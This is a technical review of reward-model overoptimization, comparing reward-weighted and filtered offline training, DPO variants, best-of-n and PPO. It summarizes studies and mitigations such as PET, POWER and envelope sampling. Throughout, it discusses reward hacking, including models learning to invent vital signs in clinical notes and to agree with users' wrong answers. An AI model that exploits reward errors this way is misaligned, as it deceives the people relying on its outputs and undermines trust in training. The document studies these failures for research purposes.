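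In a second set of runs, they added noise by drawing each preference label at random from the standard preference formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fits fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. They suggest that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern is clear.

These results are good evidence that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that growth follows √(log M) specifically. Growth in proportion to log M fitted the smallest reward model almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The square-root form fitted significantly better for both larger reward models when the labels were clean. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over such a short range the two curves have nearly the same shape.

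The preference for √(log M) comes mainly from a theoretical model. It treats the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and assumes that each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. If training may move the model by at most K nats, the gain in true reward over the starting model satisfies

gain ≤ s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

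The first limit comes from the distance K, since a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate much on the best responses. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. About 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve lies about s·√(2 log(2pM)) above the average. The comparisons don't help rank the remaining responses. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the bound.

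They therefore recommend increasing the KL budget K in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller budget, developers miss improvement that their comparisons could support, and with a larger one they risk overoptimization. Taken literally, the rule would justify about 6 more nats for 500 times as many comparisons. It doesn't give a starting value for K, because nobody knows p for a real collection of prompts.

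The theorem also explains why the true reward stops rising better than it explains why it falls. The theorem's reward model is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models lack that property, so the fall past the peak has to come from how a network fits its comparisons and generalizes from them. The experiment also favours the reward model, which learned from responses by the same chat model whose responses it later scored. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual training of a language model to future work.

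Most offline datasets keep K small automatically, since the limit of log N for 4 responses per prompt is far below log M for any of these reward models. But a budget based on M doesn't account for a rare kind of answer that the reward model badly overrates. In the three-answer example, exponential weighting has already eliminated nearly all of the true reward at 1.55 nats.

### Making the reward model more cautious

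Developers can also lower the scores that selection is most likely to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes PET, which fine-tunes an ordinary reward model for this purpose (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). At each step, a language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and PET selects the one that the current reward model scores highest. PET then lowers the average score of the selected responses relative to responses from a reference model. A second term in the loss penalises the reward model whenever its scores conflict with the annotators' comparisons, so a response keeps a high score mainly when the comparisons support it.

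Their guarantee mainly assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that the comparisons cover the kind of responses a good model would give. It then compares best-of-n on the pessimistic reward model with best-of-n on any other reward model. If the comparisons also cover the responses the other model would pick, then with high probability the pessimistic model falls short by at most an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

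In summarisation tests with 1-billion-parameter models, a larger language model compared the summaries with human ones. With best-of-64, the win rate rose from 32.0% on the ordinary reward model to 39.2% on the pessimistic one produced by PET, which also helped at n = 16, 32 and 128. PPO with no KL penalty won 7.2% of comparisons on the ordinary reward model and 40.8% on the pessimistic one, even though the policy trained on the pessimistic model had moved 114 nats from the reference. This shows that PET removed errors that unrestrained optimisation would have exploited. The practical gain was small, however, because PPO on the ordinary reward model with the usual KL penalty already won 40.2%. The advantage was clearer on a task where models continue film reviews in a positive tone and the true reward is known. PET with PPO scored 98.3 on that task, against 91.8 for penalised PPO.

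PET deals only with overrated responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) names errors in both directions, which arise when a response appears in few comparisons and by chance looks better or worse than it is. In Type I reward hacking, training promotes a bad response that looks good, while in Type II it makes the model worse by demoting a good response that looks bad. A single comparison can mislead, because a response one point worse than its rival still wins 27% of the time.

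Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both types occur with several methods that fit a language model directly to comparisons, including DPO and χPO. In their Type I example, the data cover the best of three choices well, but a single unlucky comparison promotes a bad one. The methods then lose more than 0.15 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least about 10%. Staying close to the initial model in KL divergence doesn't prevent this. The result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO, which assumes that the comparisons are of the initial model's own responses. Rashidinejad and Tian also allow comparisons of other responses, such as other models', which many developers use.

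The paper's method, POWER, counters Type I by optimizing for the worst-case reward function among those that fit the comparisons well. It also adds an entropy term, weighted by response length, that keeps the model from concentrating on a few responses. Under assumptions similar to PET's, POWER performs comparably to the best model that the comparisons cover. POWER doesn't help with Type II, so the paper adds dynamic labels, which gradually move each preference label towards the model's own predicted preference. Pairs with little data soon stop affecting the model, while well-covered pairs continue to train it.

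The combined method, POWER-DL, raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 18.5% with DPO to 31.5% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and from 10.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard. These were the largest gains, and they came from training on an existing dataset of 7,000 comparisons. The gains were mostly smaller when the comparisons came from the initial model's own responses, which fits the theory. But both benchmarks use an AI judge to measure overall quality, so the results can't separate reduced exploitation from other benefits of the method.

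Neither method trained the language model with reward weighting, but the distinction between the two types of error still applies. An overrated response gets too much weight. An underrated one gets too little, and the trained model produces it less often if its weight is below average.

The guarantees for PET and POWER, like the proof for χPO, assume that annotators' choices follow the true reward apart from random noise. If the deceptive answers in the three-answer example scored highly because they deceived the annotators, the annotators would have preferred those answers in the comparison data, and caution about poorly covered responses would not remove the error.

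### Choosing which responses experts should check

Someone with better judgement than the original annotators can correct such errors, but only after seeing an affected response. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study how to use a small number of expert labels before training begins. Developers usually label typical responses from the current model. In the three-answer example, only one such response in a hundred would be deceptive, compared with nearly half of the responses from a model already trained at β = 1/2.

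Their method, envelope sampling, builds on this contrast. The envelope gives each response the highest probability it could reach after training on any reward function that might plausibly be the true one, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Developers draw the responses for expert review from this distribution. They can do this by training or simulating a model optimised for the uncorrected reward and keeping its less probable responses more often.

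The justification is a bound on the shortfall in true reward, after subtracting the usual KL penalty, compared with training on the true reward itself:

shortfall ≤ C·v/(2β)

Here v is the variance of the error remaining after the correction, measured over the distribution the labelled responses came from. C is the largest factor by which training could make a response more probable than it is in that distribution. The envelope minimises the worst case of C. The main assumption is that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within a known distance of the original one. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this assumption.

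In a simplified model with one good response and K kinds of bad response whose total probability is ε, finding every bad kind by labelling typical responses takes on the order of (K/ε)·log K labels. Envelope sampling needs on the order of K log K, and no other way of choosing responses does fundamentally better. With ε = 1%, envelope sampling needs about one-hundredth as many labels.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions for which the user had already endorsed a wrong answer. The answering model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it gave the user's 3.1% of the time. A judge model rewarded agreement with the user. They computed the exact exponentially weighted distribution that an ideal reward-weighted fit would produce at β = 1/4, and its error rate was 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above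 33%, because nearly all those labels went to correct answers. The same number of labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, using DPO on the preferences of an AI judge. The judge rewarded complete documentation and therefore overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model labelled eight notes in place of the physician, and another rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing them. When the eight were typical notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, it fell to 1.0%. Judged quality was 0.651 for the untrained model, 0.563 after training with typical notes, and 0.658 after training with notes from the envelope. Envelope sampling therefore prevented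 a large loss, but training still hardly improved the notes.

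## Does the trained model stay within its dataset?

The limits on how far reward weighting can change a model assume an exact fit to the collected responses. A language model only approximates that fit and gives every string some probability, so it stays within its dataset only approximately. Training can also make uncollected responses more probable, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt.

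Suppose a training step of size η raises the probability of a response y to prompt x, with weight w. For a small step, the log-probability of any other response y′, to the same prompt or a different one, changes by

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η·w·K, where K = ∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the response's probability fastest, and K is the dot product of two of these gradients. K is positive when a small step along one gradient raises the probability of both responses. If each prompt had its own parameters, K would be zero between prompts. In a shared network, training on a long, confident answer to one question can make long, confident answers to other questions more probable, and a larger weight on the training example strengthens the effect. The spread of goblin metaphors from ChatGPT's Nerdy setting to its other conversations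 fits this pattern.

### One response per prompt

Generalisation matters most when the dataset has only one response per prompt. The loss for such a prompt is −w log π(y|x), which is minimised at π(y|x) = 1 for every positive weight, so an exact fit gives each collected response probability 1, whatever its learned reward or the temperature. Plain fine-tuning would produce the same model, so the weights can neither improve it nor make it exploit the reward model's errors. With two responses to a prompt, the weights do matter, because an exact fit gives the responses probabilities w₁/(w₁+w₂) and w₂/(w₁+w₂). Filtering differs slightly because a weight of 0 removes a single-response prompt from the loss, so the loss no longer constrains the model's answer to that prompt.

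Image classifiers have the same structure, with one label per image, and in experiments on them, the weights lost their effect as training continued. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed how many test images the network classified as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after enough passes over the data. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiments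 and reached the same conclusion.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for linear models with more parameters than examples, and for very wide neural networks. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In the linear case, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights only change the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point reachable in this way fits every example, so training ends there whatever the weights. Regularisation changes the result only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. The proof requires every weight to stay above zero, so it doesn't cover filtering.

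Language-model fine-tuning often stops after one or a few passes over the data, long before the network has memorised paragraph-length responses. At that stage, weights affect the model by acting like a separate learning rate for each example. This effect comes from incomplete fitting and generalisation, which the exact-fit argument does not cover.

Suppose a dataset has 900 general questions and 100 medical ones, with one answer to each. Half of the general answers sound confident, but none of the medical ones do. The reward model scores every confident answer one point too high and is otherwise accurate, and β = 1. A network that memorised the dataset would answer the 100 medical questions cautiously, whatever the weights. A network with one tone setting for all prompts would match the weighted average over the dataset. It would sound confident 69% of the time on both general and medical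 questions, compared with 45% under equal weights.

The density-ratio cap still holds for the dataset as a whole, since 69% is about 1.5 times 45%, which the weights allow. It fails for the medical questions, where confident answers went from none in the data to more than two thirds. Plain fine-tuning with equal weights would have caused part of this increase, because it generalises too. A real network lies somewhere between the two extremes, and the weights alone don't determine where.

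### Errors that many prompts share

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured how shared parameters spread a reward error from one prompt to others. They used online reinforcement learning on a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The task was 64 single-digit multiplication problems with two-digit answers. For each problem, an automatic checker gave a reward of 1 to the correct answer and, by design, to one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer but kept the total number of errors at 64.

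They tracked the share of rewarded answers that were wrong. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which is also the optimum of the weighted loss, this share can't change, because right and wrong answers with the same reward get the same weight and keep their relative probabilities.

The trained network departed from this in both directions. The share of wrong answers started at 12.8%. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem. When the same wrong answer earned a reward on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0%, but runs varied too much to call that a rise. With three times the learning rate, the share grew by 60 percentage points when the error was rewarded on all 64 problems, and still fell by about 10 points when each error was rewarded on only one. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing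 an error made almost no difference, so shared parameters had caused the effect.

The formula for a single training step explains why rewarding a wrong answer on one problem tends to make it more probable on others, and why training on a problem where that answer earns nothing tends to make it less probable on others. If the checker wrongly rewards an answer on almost every problem, little of the training makes that answer less probable.

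This is relevant to reward weighting because the two methods start with the same update. If the training responses come from the starting model, the expected first step of reward weighting averages w·∇log π over them, and that of online training averages r̂·∇log π over the same distribution. Li and colleagues subtracted the average reward, which leaves the expected step unchanged. Their measurements at the starting model therefore also apply to a filter that keeps the answers the checker accepts. In those measurements, the upward push on wrong answers from other problems was almost twice as large for the most shared errors as for the least shared.

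In later steps, offline training keeps using the original responses, while online training samples from a model that has already shifted. In the original responses, 12.8% of the rewarded answers are wrong, and returning to them should pull the offline model back towards that share. Li and colleagues did not test offline training, and they planted the errors themselves, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

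They also compared two ways of repairing the checker in a network trained to produce both a wrong answer common to all problems and a different wrong answer for each problem. Each repair removed 64 errors, but removing those for the common wrong answer left true accuracy higher than removing the scattered ones, by 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate and 8 points at the lower one. A reward model's average error over a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how far an error will spread. Bonuses for length or a confident tone are errors shared across many problems, like the common wrong answer.

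### When a few examples dominate

Generalisation is less reliable when training rests on few examples, and steep weights can reduce a large dataset to a small one. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal, and it falls to 1 when a single example has all the weight. If 990 of 1,000 examples have weight 1 and the other ten have weight 100, the effective sample size is 1,990²/100,990, or about 39, and those ten supply about half of the total weight. If four of the ten happen to open with the same phrase, the weighted data provide little evidence against opening every answer that way.

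For exponential weights on normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, the effective share of a large dataset is exp(−1/β²). This is 96% at Hu and colleagues' setting of β = 5, 37% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.5. The share also equals 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence of the weighted dataset from the unweighted one, so χ² both limits how much reward errors can grow and measures how much data training has lost. At β = 0.5, the average error can grow by a factor of up to 7.4, and the examples that still count are mostly those with the highest learned reward, where selection concentrates overrated responses.

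Robot control experiments provide direct evidence of overfitting under steep weights. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which applies reward weighting to individual actions. Each recorded action gets a weight of exp(α·A), where A is its estimated advantage over the typical action in that situation and α corresponds to 1/β. They point out that one action with weight e¹⁰ can dominate others with weights like e². It counts as much as almost 3,000 of them. On a maze task with the smallest dataset (100,000 examples), they compared training loss with held-out loss and found that α = 3 caused severe overfitting.

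Park and colleagues also describe the one-response problem in control tasks. AWR gives every recorded action a positive weight, so training can raise the probability of bad actions as well as good ones. If each situation occurs only once in the data and the network is flexible enough, it can memorise every recorded action, which gives the same result as unweighted imitation.

### Overoptimization on fixed pairs

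Published experiments on language models that train on fixed data have mostly used DPO and related methods, which train on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how the loss depends on the gap between the two responses' log density ratios. DPO uses the standard preference formula, IPO aims for a fixed gap, and SLiC stops increasing the gap once it is large enough. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of regularisation for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and they used the win rate as a proxy for true reward.

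The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model, even though training never generated a new response. Many of the weakly regularised models did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

They fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for online reinforcement learning:

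R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

The constants a and b are fitted. The curve rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for this exact curve.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well the length of a response to a held-out prompt predicted its log density ratio. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more in models that had moved less from the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest features that separate preferred from rejected responses. Correcting for length in the loss didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length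 was not the only feature the models exploited.

Like the DPO collapse that Huang and colleagues measured, these results are only indirect evidence about reward weighting, because DPO-style losses also push down rejected responses. Such a loss depends only on the difference between two responses, so it doesn't determine their total probability. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever these two responses are equally probable, whether they share all the probability or almost all of it goes to the third response, which nobody collected.

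The weighted loss penalizes any probability placed on responses outside the dataset. With equal weights on two of three possible responses, it is −log π(y₁) − log π(y₂), which has a single minimum at probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In a small test with a recurrent network and one comparison between two sequences, all three preference methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and lowered the probability of both compared sequences. The weighted loss has no term that favors this. The length result is more relevant to reward weighting, because a weighted loss also acts through shared parameters, and the model could learn to use length as a simple predictor of high weight.

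Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace part of the problem to how DPO restrains the model. Part of the DPO loss grows with the square of the gap between the log density ratios of the two responses in a pair. This part acts like a KL penalty if the pairs come from the current model. With fixed pairs from the reference model, it restrains the model only on the reference model's responses, so it weakens as the model moves away from them.

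Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by the density ratios of its two responses, π_θ/π_ref, where π_θ is the model in training. This is importance sampling, which estimates an average over the current model's responses from data that another model produced. A cap on the multiplier keeps a few pairs from dominating the loss. As the model assigns less probability to the collected responses, their ratios shrink, and so do the updates. Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to stopping training early.

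They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same summarisation task, using a gold reward model. With weak regularisation, DPO and most of its variants reached their best win rates after 30–40% of the data and then declined, though χPO held up. The importance-weighted version stayed level or kept improving, and it stopped moving at a √KL of about 5.5, or a KL of about 30 nats. An exact reweighting of two responses per prompt could move the model at most 0.69 nats from a plain fit to the same responses. The importance-weighted version therefore prevented overoptimization in this test, but the model ended up well outside the range that the exact-fit limits describe.

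The gains on general instructions were smaller. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the importance-weighted model's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the importance-weighted model scored 6.33%, between DPO's 5.81% and χPO's 6.85%.

### How far weighted training leaves the recorded actions

Park and colleagues compared AWR, which uses purely positive weights, with DDPG+BC, which can search beyond the data. They trained a network on recorded data to estimate the value of each action, then used it to train a controller with each method. AWR copies recorded actions in proportion to their weights. DDPG+BC changes the controller's action in whatever direction raises the estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

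AWR's actions were always weighted averages of the recorded ones. In a simulated walking task, AWR's actions clustered around the middle of the range, while DDPG+BC's spread more widely. Given the same value estimates, AWR scored 99 on that task and DDPG+BC scored 191. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. The value estimates came from the tasks' real rewards, so the comparison measures how much performance AWR loses by staying close to the data, but doesn't test whether staying close protects against a wrong reward.

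Staying within the convex hull also doesn't guarantee staying within the data. If some recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle and others steered right, the average action is to drive straight into it. A language model can't directly average two whole responses, but it can combine traits that never occurred together in the dataset, such as the length of one answer and the invented citations of another.

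A controller can also reach situations that the dataset doesn't contain. Park and colleagues trained agents on recorded data in six tasks, continued the training online, and measured how far the agents' actions differed from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the online training reduced this error only in situations that the agents themselves reached, and barely changed it in recorded situations, including held-out ones. The error in the situations the agents reached was the best predictor of performance. A similar problem arises within a single response from a language model, because each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next. An opening that is slightly unlike any collected answer can lead to a context that no training example covers, and what the model writes from there depends on how it generalises.

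## Is online reinforcement learning exploited more when the two are compared?

Reward weighting and online reinforcement learning can both exploit a reward model, and the amount depends on how hard each one optimises. Plain fine-tuning ignores the learned reward, so it never exploits the reward model's errors, but it doesn't benefit from the model either. Reward weighting at a high temperature is close to plain fine-tuning. If it looks safer than a long PPO run, that may only be because it optimised less, and comparing the two final models can't rule this out.

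### What to hold equal

Experimenters can make the comparison fairer in several ways, and each answers a different question. They can compare the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model to see which gets more true reward from the same amount of change. They can compare them at equal learned reward to see how much of each method's apparent gain is real, which is the most direct test of exploitation. Comparing the best true reward each method reaches during training helps a developer choose between them, provided the developer can tell when to stop. Each comparison needs a true reward that neither method optimised, and some published comparisons lack one.

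The comparison also depends on how errors are counted. One common measure is the share of all rewarded responses that are wrong, pooled over prompts. Li and colleagues point out that this share can rise even when the balance between right and wrong rewarded answers stays the same on every prompt. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, while on a hard question both rates are 5%. Across the two questions, 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. If filtering removes every rejected answer, the hard question supplies as many accepted answers as the easy one, and the pooled share rises to 31%. In their multiplication task, this effect alone added 5.7 percentage points. Computing the share for each prompt and then averaging avoids the problem.

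### Best-of-n against PPO

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO on the same reward models, using their gold model as the true reward. Best-of-n is the part of the experiment that resembles offline selection, because it only returns responses that the starting model wrote. PPO ran without a penalty on its distance from the starting model. Let d again be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. These curves then fitted the gold score R:

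best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to temperature. Roughly, α measures how much true reward each unit of distance d brings, and β how quickly that benefit erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to the starting score at four times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO curve, whose form Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO and its relatives, falls back to the starting score at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold score for n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

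PPO needed more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did to improve the gold score, and also more to damage it. KL grows with log n for best-of-n, but grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps for PPO. Comparing the two methods at equal KL can therefore make PPO look ineffective close to the starting model and safe far from it.

The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal learned reward. Early on, PPO, the online method, had lower true reward than best-of-n at the same learned reward, but its true reward later peaked higher. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on the measure used.

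This is a problem for the support argument. Best-of-n only selects among the starting model's own responses, and the reward models had been trained on pairs of responses from such a model. The gold score still rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall came from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is the same problem the support argument describes. Strong selection evidently finds such responses even among the starting model's own output. Restricting the support limited how far selection could go, since each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples, but it did not make a given gain in learned reward more genuine.

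The KL penalty that usually restrains PPO didn't reduce exploitation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With the penalty, PPO earned more learned reward at a given KL divergence but no more true reward, so the penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Best-of-n only picks among responses, whereas reward weighting fits a network to them, which can add errors through generalisation. The experiment therefore tests selection well, but it probably makes offline training look better than it is.

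### Weighted and filtered training against PPO

Hu and colleagues compared reward-weighted training with PPO, which used the prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the models' answers to 160 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training method | Average GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|
| Exponential reward weighting | 5.62 |
| Filtering | 6.05 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.45 |
| PPO | 7.02 |
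| Reward-conditioned training | 7.06 |

Reward weighting came last. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should take priority, the weighted model answered only "Technological progress". GPT-4 gave that answer 4 points and PPO's longer answer 8. Human reviewers also ranked reward weighting last, but they ranked filtering above plain fine-tuning, so the results on filtering are mixed.

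Selection at β = 5 was too mild for the low rating to be evidence of exploitation. The data is a more likely cause, because the scored responses came partly from the comparisons used to train the reward model and so probably included some that annotators had rejected. A response one standard deviation below average still got a weight of 0.82, so the weighted model learned from it almost as much as from an average one.

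The result is also not evidence that reward weighting is safe. Hu and colleagues tested one temperature and had no held-out true reward, so they could not tell whether reward weighting would have performed worse under stronger selection. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't address problems that arise outside the data distribution.

The best offline method was reward-conditioned training, which is also the one we have least reason to expect to stay within the data. During training, the prompt includes the response's score, and at test time the user asks for a high score. Hu and colleagues asked for 5.0, although most of the training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. The model had few examples with such high scores and must have generalised from lower ones, so we can infer little about its answers from the caps on density ratios.

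The judges could also miss the kind of error at issue. The human reviewers rated content, clarity and friendliness but not truthfulness. When asked how many text messages people send in a minute, the reward-conditioned model said 200 million and cited a report, while PPO's model said 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. At least one answer was badly wrong. GPT-4 gave the first answer 9 points and the second 7, and praised the first for its detail.

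In Baheti and colleagues' main experiment, the offline methods did better than PPO. The researchers trained each version of the 7-billion-parameter dialogue model three times with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and gave PPO 2.6 times as many training steps as the offline methods. A larger reward model then scored the responses to 8,207 test prompts. The table gives the average reward from the larger model and the average response length.

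| Training method | Judged reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Simple reward weighting | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

Simple reward weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by its reward, beat plain fine-tuning by about 3 points, and A-LoL's stricter selection added another 2.5. Training used only one response per prompt, so these gains must have come from generalisation between prompts.

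PPO nearly matched A-LoL on prompts that tested harmlessness, at 64.0 against 64.3, but scored about 10 points lower on the basic helpfulness prompts. Exploiting a reward model that overrates caution would produce short, cautious answers, but so could a poorly tuned PPO run, and the table isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

The judge was not an independent true reward, because it came from the same OpenAssistant family as the reward model used in training. Errors shared by the two models would raise the score of any method that optimised hard, so they can't explain PPO's low score, but they could inflate the gains of A-LoL and DPO. The judge ranked DPO slightly above A-LoL, whereas GPT-4 preferred A-LoL's answers to the test set's preferred ones in 53.8% of helpfulness comparisons and DPO's in 41.2%. Baheti and colleagues left PPO out of the GPT-4 and human evaluations.

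### The same loss, with and without new samples

A cleaner design changes only where the responses come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline IPO on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A golden preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human annotators and relabelled every pair of responses. In the offline runs, a language model with 770 million parameters trained directly on these labels. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size was first trained on the labels, then used to label new pairs that the language model generated during training.

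Only the online runs had a learned reward to exploit. Tang and colleagues measured true performance as the share of 2,048 prompts on which the golden model preferred the trained model's response to a fixed opponent's. In both kinds of training, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online training generally did better at equal KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, by a clear margin on summarisation and helpfulness and by less on the other two.

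The comparison, if anything, favoured offline training, because Tang and colleagues tried different learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths offline but kept one fixed setting online. Both kinds of run used the same loss, which reduces the usual worry about comparing methods by KL divergence. The preference model became less accurate as the online model's responses moved away from the pairs the preference model was trained on, as the support argument predicts, but online training still performed better.

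The offline runs used no learned reward model, so their decline can't be exploitation in the strict sense. It must come from the loss and how the network generalised from fixed pairs. The shape of the loss seems to matter little, since *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) reports similar peaks at similar KL divergences for several preference losses trained offline. DPO's regularisation weakens on fixed pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues suspect also explains the gap between online and offline training.

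Tang and colleagues then tested whether offline training suffers because its dataset contains too few kinds of response. They saved every pair of responses from an online run, with the preference model's judgements, and trained offline on them. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because every update is the same. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the online advantage disappeared on every dataset except the general chat one. IPO therefore needed to train on responses while they were still close to what the current model would write.

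Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues collected pairs of responses from the final online models, which had high win rates, and relabelled them with the golden model. Offline IPO on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. It did better on pairs with at least one response from the starting model, apparently because it could then make a solid first improvement, much as online training does at the beginning.

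Tang and colleagues also tested a method close to reward weighting. They replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on only the winning response from each pair, which amounts to weights of 1 and 0. Offline training again did worse than online training, except on the chat dataset, where it did as well or slightly better at large KL divergences. But this time, offline training on the shuffled online responses matched online training. The choice of responses therefore seems to explain most of the gap for this method, and their order matters much less than it does for IPO.

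Offline filtering used the golden model's own labels, so it had no reward-model errors to exploit. It performed worse because its dataset was fixed. Exactly fitting the better of two responses moves a model at most 0.19 nats from the distribution that produced them, while online filtering can select again after every update. The experiment didn't try offline filtering on the original pairs with the preference model's imperfect labels, which would test the safety claim directly.

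Tang and colleagues also trained language models with 3 and 11 billion parameters. Larger models reached higher peak performance, but the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly. Their models and datasets are small by current standards, and they acknowledge that stronger models might change the result.

### Does an offline phase protect later online training?

Developers often train a model offline first and then continue online. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that an offline phase that keeps the model close to responses the reward model scores accurately makes exploitation worse in later online training, although such a phase should give a safer starting point. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three strengths of regularisation, then continued online against the average score of three small reward models. They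 measured true reward as the share of school mathematics problems the model answered correctly.

Sahoo and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the learned and true rewards by their sizes at the start of online training, subtracting the scaled true reward from the scaled learned reward, and adding up the positive gaps over the run. The total rose from 31.1 with the weakest regularisation to 43.0 and 145.8 with stronger regularisation. They conclude that more cautious offline training makes online exploitation worse.

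The evidence is too weak to support this claim. With only three regularisation settings, the damage would follow their order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of the run, which means the learned reward had grown less than the true reward on this scale. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the sign the opposite way. Under the weakest regularisation, the gap reached about minus 3 million, which suggests the calculation divided by a starting value of almost zero. The total leaves out every period when the gap was negative.

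The experiment also can't separate the effects of offline regularisation from those of the online KL penalty, because one setting controls the strength of both. Sahoo and colleagues argue that strong regularisation lowers the entropy of the model's responses and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the three models had nearly identical entropy before online training, and stronger regularisation put their responses slightly closer to that data. The paper's appendix proves that entropy rises with regularisation, contradicting the main text. The offline phase used DPO, so even a sound result would be weak evidence about reward weighting.

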